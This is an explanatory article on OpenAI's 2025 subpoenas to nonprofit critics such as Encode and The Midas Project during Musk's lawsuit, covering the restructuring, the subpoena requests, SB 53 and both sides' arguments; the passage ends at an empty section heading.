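# OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to nonprofit critics and legal pressure on AI watchdogs

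## The Musk lawsuit, OpenAI's restructuring and the groups that opposed it

While defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofit organisations that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, which a party's lawyers issue under a court's authority. OpenAI wanted to know who funded these groups, whom they had talked to and, in some cases, what they had done on AI legislation. The company describes this as routine fact-finding about a rival's campaign against it, while the recipients describe it as intimidation.

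None of the seven was a party to Musk's lawsuit. But several had opposed the change he was trying to stop in court, OpenAI's move away from its origins as a charity, and OpenAI's suspicion started from that overlap.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

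By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, and they disagreed over what to do about it. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) says he agreed that the lab needed a for-profit arm but demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive's job. The others refused. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, but they refused that too, and he left the board in February 2018. Musk instead alleges that Altman and Brockman pretended to share his worries about AI, took millions from him for a charity and used the money to build a for-profit giant, according to the summary of his complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

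In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed ceiling, any excess went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. By 2024, according to OpenAI, this arrangement had made it harder to raise money. The company told the court that its rivals could all offer ordinary shares, and that its latest investors had insisted on a right to take their money back, with interest, if it failed to simplify its structure.

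In late December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old subsidiary for shares in the new company and would no longer run the business. OpenAI has always objected to calling this plan a "conversion", because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be very rich, but OpenAI's critics cared more about who would control the business.

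On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation after all. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to stop the deal. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft received 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on profits. The critics had won something on control, but how much is debatable because the foundation and the company it supervises started out with nearly the same people on their boards.

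### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI twice. ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* covers the first suit, which he filed in a California state court in February 2024. He said Altman and Brockman had agreed to keep the company a nonprofit. He withdrew the suit in June, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court in August. By November, the new complaint contained 26 claims, from breach of charitable trust to antitrust violations and racketeering. Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft had become a defendant. The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland.

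At the end of November 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would freeze the restructuring and several of OpenAI's business dealings while the case went on. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the central question, whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, "a toss-up". That was too uncertain for an injunction, but she offered an early trial on the question because of the public interest at stake.

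On 10 February, six days after the hearing on his motion, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer that week. According to Fortune (2025), the judge wrote that the bid undermined Musk's claim that the restructuring would do him irreparable harm.

On 9 April 2025, OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI in his lawsuit, centred on the bid. One is for unfair competition under California law and the other for interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both depend on the allegation that the offer was a sham, meant to disrupt fundraising and push up the price of the restructuring. OpenAI pointed out that the letter came with no evidence of financing, that the investors had done no research into the business and that some of them remained unidentified. It traced the exact figure,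 $97.375 billion, to a joke about a character in a science fiction novel. One backer, Ron Baron, had told CNBC that his commitment was $5 million, and had suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence from the other and from outsiders.

OpenAI presented the bid as part of a "years-long campaign of harassment". It said that in 2023 Musk had publicly backed a six-month moratorium on advanced AI while quietly setting up xAI, and had demanded confidential company records while claiming to be a worried former donor. According to OpenAI, he followed this with a stream of abuse on his social media platform X, a lawsuit he dropped at the last minute, and letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI did not accuse any nonprofit critic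 of taking part. But it did describe Musk's opposition to the restructuring as one of his tactics ("Pretending to represent the public"), and a company that saw his opposition this way could easily wonder about others who opposed the restructuring in the public's name.

Musk asked the judge to dismiss or postpone OpenAI's counterclaims. She declined on 12 August 2025, finding the allegations legally sufficient, as Sophia (2025) reported in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*. The litigation privilege, which protects what people say in the course of a lawsuit, did not help Musk because his statements to the media about the bid were too far removed from courtroom advocacy, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). In the same ruling, the judge also dismissed his racketeering claims, Swift (2025)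 reported in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*.

In finding the claim sufficient, the judge decided that the law would offer a remedy if the allegations were true, but not whether they were true. The alleged campaign therefore remained an issue on which OpenAI could seek evidence. The court was also handling a separate dispute that summer over how far that search could reach.

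On 24 April 2026, before the trial, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims, leaving two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status. The jury's verdict would only advise the judge.

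On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had expired. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury had not ruled on the merits of Musk's complaint. The verdict form, which The Decoder reproduced in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), contained only questions about the time limit. The verdict therefore did not resolve whether OpenAI betrayed a charity or whether Musk ran a campaign of harassment against it.

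Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's article reports only that announcement, not a filed appeal. An appeal would be hard to win. DW reported that the judge called whether Musk had sued too late a factual issue, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

### The groups that opposed the restructuring

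Encode, a youth-led organisation that works on AI policy, was the critic most closely connected to Musk's lawsuit. On 27 December 2024 it asked to file an amicus brief, which lets an outsider offer the court an argument without joining the case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request for an injunction that would stop the restructuring. It took no position on his antitrust complaints.

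Encode started from the rule that a judge considering an injunction must consider the public interest when the effects reach beyond the parties. It said the safety of advanced AI is such an interest, and cited a 2023 statement, signed by Altman, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Under Delaware law, it argued, directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose, but directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance that purpose against profit and owe the public no duty that anyone outside could enforce. Encode concluded that moving control from the charity to a public benefit corporation would end the commitment that had justified OpenAI's unusual structure.

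Encode gave two examples of what might be lost. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Encode could not see how a company with investors to repay could honour this. The board would also lose the power to cancel all equity if safety required it, which Altman had described in 2022 as part of the capped-profit structure.

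In the last and boldest step of its brief, Encode argued that if OpenAI is right about what it is building, control over AGI is itself a charitable asset, and the nonprofit should not sell it to a for-profit enterprise at any price. Six weeks later, Musk's consortium, which included xAI, offered to buy the nonprofit's assets. Encode's reasoning would have ruled out that sale too, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the brief was a service to Musk.

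Encode's brief included a standard declaration that no party's lawyer had written any of it and that nobody except Encode or its counsel had contributed money meant for preparing or submitting it. The declaration did not cover Encode's general funding, which OpenAI later also wanted to know about. Musk's side had consented to the filing, while OpenAI and Microsoft had not.

The court accepted the brief but later refused the injunction. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a similar brief in April 2025. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected it on 1 May in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

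Most of the other campaigns went nowhere near the Oakland courtroom. They addressed the two attorneys general, or the public:

- The San Francisco Foundation, a community philanthropy, led a coalition of California nonprofits that petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in early 2025. Their main worry was money. They wanted him to make sure that assets built up under a charity's name were valued fairly and stayed in charitable hands.
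- Not For Private Gain was an open letter of April 2025 to both attorneys general, from former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It asked them to keep the nonprofit in control. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who signed Encode's brief, was one of its organisers. The group wrote again after OpenAI's change of plan in May, unpersuaded that the new version preserved real control.
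- The OpenAI Files, an online archive, appeared in June 2025. The Midas Project, a small watchdog (an independent group that tracks what AI companies do and whether they keep their commitments), compiled it with the Tech Oversight Project, drawing together documents and press reports about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety practices.
- The Midas Project also organised an open letter that August, which asked OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring and to say, among other things, whether its legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit would survive.
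- Ekō, an international group that campaigns against corporate abuses, mobilised its supporters against the restructuring as well.

These groups did not all want the same thing. A philanthropy concerned with the value of charitable assets and a watchdog concerned with safety promises might well disagree about what makes a good settlement. But like Musk, they were opposing OpenAI, and several addressed the same two attorneys general he had been writing to.

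### SB 53 and the nonparty subpoena

Encode also clashed with the AI industry over legislation. It co-sponsored SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The subpoenas sought information about that kind of work, which was one of their more contentious features. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers that break its rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

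Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer for either side can sign and issue a subpoena to a nonparty in the court's name, and no judge reviews it first. A subpoena for documents normally contains a list of numbered demands, each called a request for production. The lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden. The requests must also be relevant, and they must be proportionate, meaning worth the burden given the needs of the case.

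The recipient of a subpoena is usually the first person with a reason to challenge it. The recipient can send written objections, generally within 14 days, and this suspends the duty to produce any documents it has objected to producing. The side that wants the documents must then negotiate or file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to enforce the subpoena. A recipient can also file a motion to quash, asking a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. One possible ground for a challenge is associational privilege, the First Amendment's protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, a court can hold it in contempt. Objecting costs little compared with most litigation, but it still takes a lawyer, and some of these organisations had only a handful of staff.

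## What the subpoenas demanded, and from whom

By 20 October 2025, seven nonprofits had disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in the Musk case. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, names all seven but gives the total as "at least seven", so others may have received subpoenas without disclosing them. OpenAI also subpoenaed three people individually: Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel; Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project; and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

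### The recipients

| Organisation | Type of group | Individual subpoenaed | Date of service | Part in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | AI policy group with three full-time staff | Nathan Calvin | August 2025 | Filed an amicus brief supporting part of Musk's request for an injunction |
| The Midas Project | AI watchdog with one employee | Tyler Johnston | 19 August 2025 (process server's visit) | None |
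| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Nonprofit working on large-scale AI risks | Max Tegmark | Tegmark: August 2025; FLI: 2 October 2025 | None known |
| San Francisco Foundation | Community philanthropy | None known | Unknown; before 20 October 2025 | None known |
| Ekō | International group campaigning against corporate abuses | None known | Unknown; before 20 October 2025 | No amicus brief |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Legal advocacy group | None known | Unknown; before 20 October 2025 | No amicus brief of its own |
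| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Coalition against OpenAI's restructuring | Possibly its chair, Jeffrey Gardner | Unknown; by September 2025 | None known |

The available dates are incomplete. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) places the subpoenas to Encode and Calvin in early August. Field gave dates for the subpoenas to Johnston, Tegmark and FLI, but not for those to the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, LASST or CANI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the San Francisco Standard wrote about CANI's subpoena in September, so CANI must have received it by then.

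It is also not entirely clear which individuals were subpoenaed. In *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, a summary of the Standard's report, Gizmodo says OpenAI sent requests to Gardner, an LSAT instructor, and subpoenaed Encode's founder. No other account mentions a subpoena to the founder, Sneha Revanur, who was still in college, and Gizmodo may have confused her with Calvin.

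Only Encode is known to have filed a brief in the lawsuit. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, pointed out on X that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not. LASST did have a link to the case, because Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who signed Encode's brief, also leads LASST.

Page thought opposition to the restructuring linked the groups. He matched each subpoenaed group he knew of to a public campaign against it: The Midas Project to the OpenAI Files, Encode and The Midas Project to the August open letter, Ekō to its own petition, and Encode and LASST to Not For Private Gain. But the Tech Oversight Project, which had also worked on the OpenAI Files, had not reported receiving a subpoena as of Field's article.

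### The nine requests to Calvin

Calvin's subpoena is the easiest to examine because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted its nine requests for production on X on 10 October 2025. He told people to judge for themselves what the requests were about. The blogger thezvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*. Six concern Musk, Meta or a bid for OpenAI. The other three concern Encode's funders, OpenAI's governance and SB 53, and could cover documents unrelated to Musk.

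Three of the six concern Musk alone. OpenAI wanted everything about any role he had in founding Encode (request 1), any money he had given it or might give it, directly or indirectly (request 4), and any involvement he had in the August open letter (request 8). They also covered Musk's companies and, in places, people acting for him. The lawyers named two associates: Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode and that nobody there has spoken to him. If so, Encode would have had little or nothing to hand over under these three requests.

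Requests 2 and 3 added FLI, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta was on the list because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his February bid. Request 2 covered any coordination with these people and organisations in Encode's "activities, advocacy, lobbying, public statements, or policy positions" about OpenAI or the lawsuit. Request 3 covered every communication with them on the same subjects, and every document that referred to such a communication. Because FLI is an advocacy group, the request would have covered an ordinary email about OpenAI from Calvin to a colleague there, even if Musk had no connection with it.

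Request 9 covered the $97.4 billion offer of February 2025 and any other "actual, potential, or contemplated bid" for all or part of OpenAI or its assets. It was not limited to bids that Calvin or Encode had taken part in, or even known about in advance. Read literally, it would cover an email in which Calvin commented on a newspaper story about the offer.

In Request 5, OpenAI asked for "documents sufficient to show" all of Encode's funding sources, including each contributor's name and the amount and date of each contribution. This was in one respect the lightest of the nine requests, since Encode could have answered it with a spreadsheet instead of searching through years of email. But it had no minimum amount or starting date, so it covered even a student who had once given $20. Request 4 already covered money from Musk, so Request 5 added all the other donors, including any who might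 have passed on Musk's money without Encode's knowledge.

Request 6, on governance, was one of the shortest and perhaps the broadest. It covered all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or organisational structure, and any "actual, contemplated, or potential change" to it. It did not mention Musk. Encode had opposed the restructuring for months, so the request would have covered much of its work on the subject, including drafts, plans, notes and correspondence with allies. Because Calvin was Encode's lawyer, some of the material he held would have been legal advice.

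Request 7 caused most of the later argument. It began with all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", followed by a longer passage, introduced by "including", about any coordination with Musk on the bill. Kwon later argued that critics were fixing on the word "all", which is standard opening language that lawyers then negotiate down, and ignoring the many other words that showed OpenAI's interest was in Musk. The wording doesn't support him, because "including" makes Musk's involvement an example of what OpenAI wanted and doesn't limit the rest. The same lawyers could have written request 7 the way they wrote request 8, on the open letter, which asked only about involvement by Musk, his companies and people acting for them.

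Calvin said complying would have meant handing over his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The bill was still before the legislature when the subpoena arrived, and OpenAI was lobbying on it too. Calvin described the separate subpoena to Encode as narrower, covering its funders and any communications with Musk, and said he might have accepted that OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had requested nothing else.

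### What OpenAI asked the others

The subpoenas to Johnston and The Midas Project were 15 pages each, and Johnston called them identical. Kwon published Johnston's as well. According to thezvi, it was mostly similar to Calvin's, with the same kinds of questions about Musk and Meta and requests for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and for everything on OpenAI's governance and any change to it. Kwon emphasised that it did not mention SB 53. Unlike Calvin's, it included a request for documents about any potential investment by a for-profit company in OpenAI or its affiliates.

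These requests concerned the core of The Midas Project's work, since it had spent much of the year collecting material on these subjects. Field reports that the sources for the OpenAI Files included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. The group also held private information about people who had signed its open letter, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures. OpenAI had asked Calvin only about Musk's involvement in that letter, but its governance request to Johnston, who organised it, would have covered the letter's files whether or not Musk was involved.

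Johnston wrote that OpenAI had asked for what was, "practically speaking", a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. This is better read as his account of what the governance request would have meant in practice, although The Decoder repeated much of it as if it were the demand itself. His account seems fair, since a message about the restructuring normally shows who sent and received it.

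LASST's subpoena also covered legislation, though not SB 53. Field reports that OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about two other California bills, AB 501 and SB 1047. AB 501 might have barred OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, so it concerned the restructuring that Musk was suing to stop. But SB 1047 dealt with safety rules for AI developers, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024, months before Musk made his bid or Encode filed its brief.

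Less is known about the remaining subpoenas:

- The San Francisco Foundation received a few specific questions about its relationship with Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, along with a request for everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and had told them then that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.
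- Ekō's subpoena included the governance request too. Page used it as his example when he argued that OpenAI had sent the same broad demand to every group he knew of.
- CANI's covered any part that Musk or Zuckerberg had played in founding it, according to a Forbes newsletter that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished.
- Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Field only that the subpoenas to the institute and to Tegmark were "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.

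The lawyers seem to have started with a common set of questions about Musk, funders and governance, then added others to suit each recipient. The questions added for Encode and LASST were about legislation.

### Service at home

Calvin's account of receiving his subpoena was the most widely shared part of the story. He wrote that he and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday night when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with the subpoena. He told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

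Kwon said it should not have been a surprise. He wrote that OpenAI had checked with its outside law firm, which had used its standard vendor for serving papers. He added that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that OpenAI understood the server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* reports that Calvin told the Standard in September, a month before Kwon's statement, that he had been getting strange calls for several days before the deputy arrived. Somebody probably did phone him, then, but it is still disputed whether he understood what the calls were about or agreed to a time. Kwon got his information on that from the law firm, which presumably got it from its vendor. Calvin's description of the calls as strange suggests that he did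 not know who was calling.

Kwon's explanation for the deputy's visit is plausible. Al-Sibai places the scene in Washington, DC, which has no sheriff's department, so the deputy was probably moonlighting. Under Rule 45, any adult who is not a party to the case can serve a subpoena, normally by handing it to the person it names, and it is ordinary to do this at the person's home. Calvin's alarm at finding a deputy at his door is still understandable.

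At 7:07 in the evening on 19 August, Johnston's roommate in Oklahoma messaged him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, a local firm. Johnston was travelling in California, and both subpoenas eventually reached him by email. He later wrote of this visit that he "got a knock at my door in Oklahoma", though his roommate had dealt with it.

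### Objections and the close of discovery

Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Encode had formally refused to produce any documents on the grounds that Musk did not fund it. He wrote on X that Encode had submitted an objection explaining why it would not provide private communications, and that OpenAI "never replied".

Kwon described more contact than that, saying that lawyers for the two sides had been in touch and that the exchanges had been civil and professional. He said Calvin's lawyer replied in some cases that the material did not exist and in others refused to respond. This fits fairly well with Calvin's account that there were no documents on Musk to provide and that the other requests were refused. The lawyers may also have talked before Encode sent its objection, and OpenAI may then have let the matter drop.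 The two men's accounts of the result do not conflict, since Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered".

Encode objected to OpenAI's request for its communications on SB 53 and refused to hand them over. It was then up to OpenAI to negotiate or to file a motion asking a judge to compel Encode to comply. Kwon wrote that discovery had closed, "and that's that", and neither he nor Calvin mentioned such a motion.

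The other recipients' responses are less clear. Johnston found a lawyer, compared notes with other groups and learned that he did not have to produce everything. Field reports that Johnston had so far avoided giving OpenAI everything it wanted, so he may have given it something. Bell and Aguirre talked to Field about how broad the requests were, but not about how their organisations had answered them.

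Meanwhile, Musk himself was resisting OpenAI's requests for evidence about the bid. Malay Mail (2025) reported in late August that his lawyers had told the court that he and xAI had already handed over their documents on the offer, and that the "expansive discovery" OpenAI wanted was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers replied that their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years". They also wanted to question Musk and the other bidders under oath, since his side had said that most of their communications about the bid were oral. On 29 August, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge had sided with Musk and postponed further discovery on the offer and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg.

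OpenAI had asked Calvin about the same subjects. It served FLI on 2 October, more than a month after Koenig's report and eight days before Kwon announced that discovery had closed. FLI might still have been within its 14 days to object at that point.

### From the San Francisco Standard to X

The San Francisco Standard published the first account in September 2025. Its reporter, Emily Shugerman, described the deputy's visit and wrote that OpenAI had asked for documents on Musk's involvement in founding Encode and for communications with him and Zuckerberg. At least two other groups had received similar demands. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the paper that the company wanted transparency about who funded these organisations.

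Thezvi, who wrote about the dispute at the time, recalled thinking that OpenAI had asked only about links to Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin knew otherwise but was keeping quiet about the SB 53 request. He told Goldman that he had not wanted the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting" while negotiations continued, so he waited until Newsom had signed it. Another reason he gave was a LinkedIn post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, which said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin thought this badly contradicted what he had seen. He pointed to a letter in which OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to count a developer as meeting California's requirements if it already had a safety deal with a federal agency or belonged to certain international frameworks.

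Calvin published his account on X on Friday, 10 October, and it spread quickly, including inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Johnston replied with a description of his own subpoena. Kwon answered Calvin that day with the list of nine requests, apparently expecting the full text to help OpenAI's case. The text confirmed that Calvin had described the SB 53 request correctly. When people asked about Johnston, who had filed nothing in the lawsuit, Kwon posted a second statement and published that subpoena too.

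Page's posts added LASST and Ekō to the known recipients. By 20 October, the San Francisco Foundation and FLI had confirmed to Field that they had also received subpoenas. Bell told Field that the subpoenas distracted from the restructuring and from the question of what would happen to assets she believed belonged to the public. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

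## OpenAI's case: finding out who was behind its opponents

OpenAI's best argument starts from its counterclaims, which accuse Musk of a long campaign of harassment. If he was running such a campaign, he had a reason to hide part of it. An attorney general could easily discount his objections to the restructuring because he owned a competitor, but would take the same objections more seriously from a charity or a youth group. If Musk had paid for or helped plan some of these groups' opposition, they would have the emails, the grant agreements and the names of any go-betweens.

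OpenAI also had reason to doubt that Musk would supply this evidence. That summer, his lawyers were resisting its requests about the bid, and his side had said that the bidders communicated mostly orally. He had also acted through other people before. OpenAI alleges in its counterclaims that he had Birchall register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies in 2017, during the founders' dispute over control. It therefore made sense to ask the groups about Birchall by name and about money Musk might have given indirectly.

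OpenAI did not have to prove a link before asking about one, since discovery is meant to establish whether one exists. Michael Page thought the subpoenas improper, but in posts that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded.

### Questions before the subpoenas

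OpenAI had first asked for this kind of information by letter. In spring 2025 its lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, wrote to CANI, which had sponsored a California bill that could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring. According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), O'Leary asked for a meeting, the names of CANI's funders and "clarification" of any affiliation with Musk or others. Her stated reason was that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's efforts. CANI was too new to have filed the tax documents that would have disclosed its funding. Its spokesperson told Politico that Musk did not fund it and named some of its backers.

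OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a 15 May letter to California's attorney general, followed similar reasoning. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him that it valued such groups' work but that their legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". It also wrote that its most powerful detractors, many of whom stood to profit if it faltered, had "sponsored a false narrative" about it.

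Both Musk and the petitioners argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, but this overlap is weak evidence of coordination. Anyone who objects to how a charity uses its assets will probably argue about charitable trusts, with or without a wealthy backer.

OpenAI was blunter on a call with nonprofits opposed to the restructuring. Gizmodo reports that a representative suggested the groups were "funded by our competitors" and asked that they "reveal themselves". In September, O'Leary complained to the San Francisco Standard that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who was really funding them. In remarks that The Decoder quotes, she said OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors" worth billions of dollars.

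O'Leary's question applied to more people than Musk. An investor in Google or Anthropic who gave money to a safety group would also have had a stake in a competitor. An interest in such ties explains OpenAI's demand for complete lists of funders better than its counterclaims do. But the counterclaims were against only Musk and xAI, so a donor with shares in Anthropic might interest OpenAI and still have nothing to do with whether Musk had harassed the company.

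### Kwon's two statements

OpenAI answered Goldman's request for comment on Calvin's account by referring her to Jason Kwon's first post on X. Thezvi reproduces that post in full, along with a second one.

Kwon began by saying that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode, whose funding "has not been fully disclosed", was one of the first outsiders to file in his support. Kwon found it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk. He said this raised "legitimate questions", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He thought that an organisation that enters a live case becomes subject to "standard legal processes", and that Encode's lawyers had probably told it to expect a subpoena.

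He then tried to calm the dispute, writing that the subpoena was a routine step and not a separate legal action against Encode or Calvin. He added that subpoenas "don't assign fault or carry penalties", and that if Encode had no relevant information, it could say so.

Much of this is accurate. Encode filed its brief within about a month of Musk's motion, and the funding declaration in it covered only the brief. A subpoena does not accuse its recipient of anything, but ignoring one can lead to penalties, so Kwon's reassurance applies only to people who respond, usually with a lawyer's help. He also wrote that Encode "chose to join Elon's legal challenge", which loosely describes an amicus brief supporting one part of one motion.

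The weakest step in OpenAI's case is Kwon's surprise that a safety group would take Musk's side. Encode had explained in the brief that it was concerned about safety and the nonprofit's control. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who studies AI alignment, replied to Kwon that most people working on AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. If he was right, Encode's position can be explained without a hidden sponsor.

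In his second statement, Kwon had to explain OpenAI's interest in Tyler Johnston, who had filed nothing in the case. Kwon wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations "joined in and ran campaigns backing his opposition" to the restructuring. He said some of them were "suddenly newly formed" and gave The Midas Project as an example. OpenAI therefore wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

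This argument is much broader than the first. Encode had attracted OpenAI's attention by going to court, but a group could now attract it just by campaigning against the restructuring after Musk had sued. OpenAI could fairly answer that a covert campaign would be unlikely to involve only groups that file briefs. But that leaves no obvious way to distinguish a suspicious group from the restructuring's many other opponents.

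In the same post, Kwon said that "all documents" is only opening language. This is a fair description of American litigation, and it fits what happened to Encode, which objected and seems never to have faced a motion to compel. A sympathetic reader could conclude that OpenAI never expected to see Calvin's messages to legislators. But Calvin says that OpenAI did not reply to Encode's objection, so on his account it dropped the request without offering to narrow it.

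### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Kwon wrote that the subpoenas were "not about opposition to regulation or SB53". He said OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and had only provided comments on harmonising it with other standards. As evidence, he said the company had been among the first to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI and was one of the few labs that let the American and British governments' AI institutes test its models. He added that during the fight over SB 1047, OpenAI had told employees they were free to support the bill publicly.

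Critics responded by citing OpenAI's letter to Newsom's office. Goldman reports that a former AI policy researcher posted it on X in early September, while the bill was still under negotiation. OpenAI wanted a federal safety agreement, or membership of an international framework such as the EU's code, to count as compliance. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. Thezvi called the letter "deeply bad faith" and said that OpenAI had opposed the bill.

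A reasonable argument for harmonisation is that when a company already reports on its safety practices to one government, having to write up the same material differently for another does little for the company and perhaps not much more for the public. Lehane made a similar argument in his LinkedIn post, praising the final law for offering "a clearer path" to matching federal standards. He said OpenAI preferred a single federal approach to a patchwork of state laws.

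Kwon cited OpenAI's signing of the EU code and its work with the federal testing institute as signs of good faith. But OpenAI had asked California to accept the same kinds of commitments in place of compliance with state rules, so it would probably have qualified at once. An agreement to let a federal agency test models also need not include what SB 53 requires, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents to the state.

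Kwon's claim is therefore defensible only if "oppose" means asking for the bill's defeat. OpenAI asked for an amendment that could have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI. His denial also doesn't explain the subpoena, because a company that was neutral on SB 53 would have had even less reason to ask for all of Calvin's documents about it.

### Outside support

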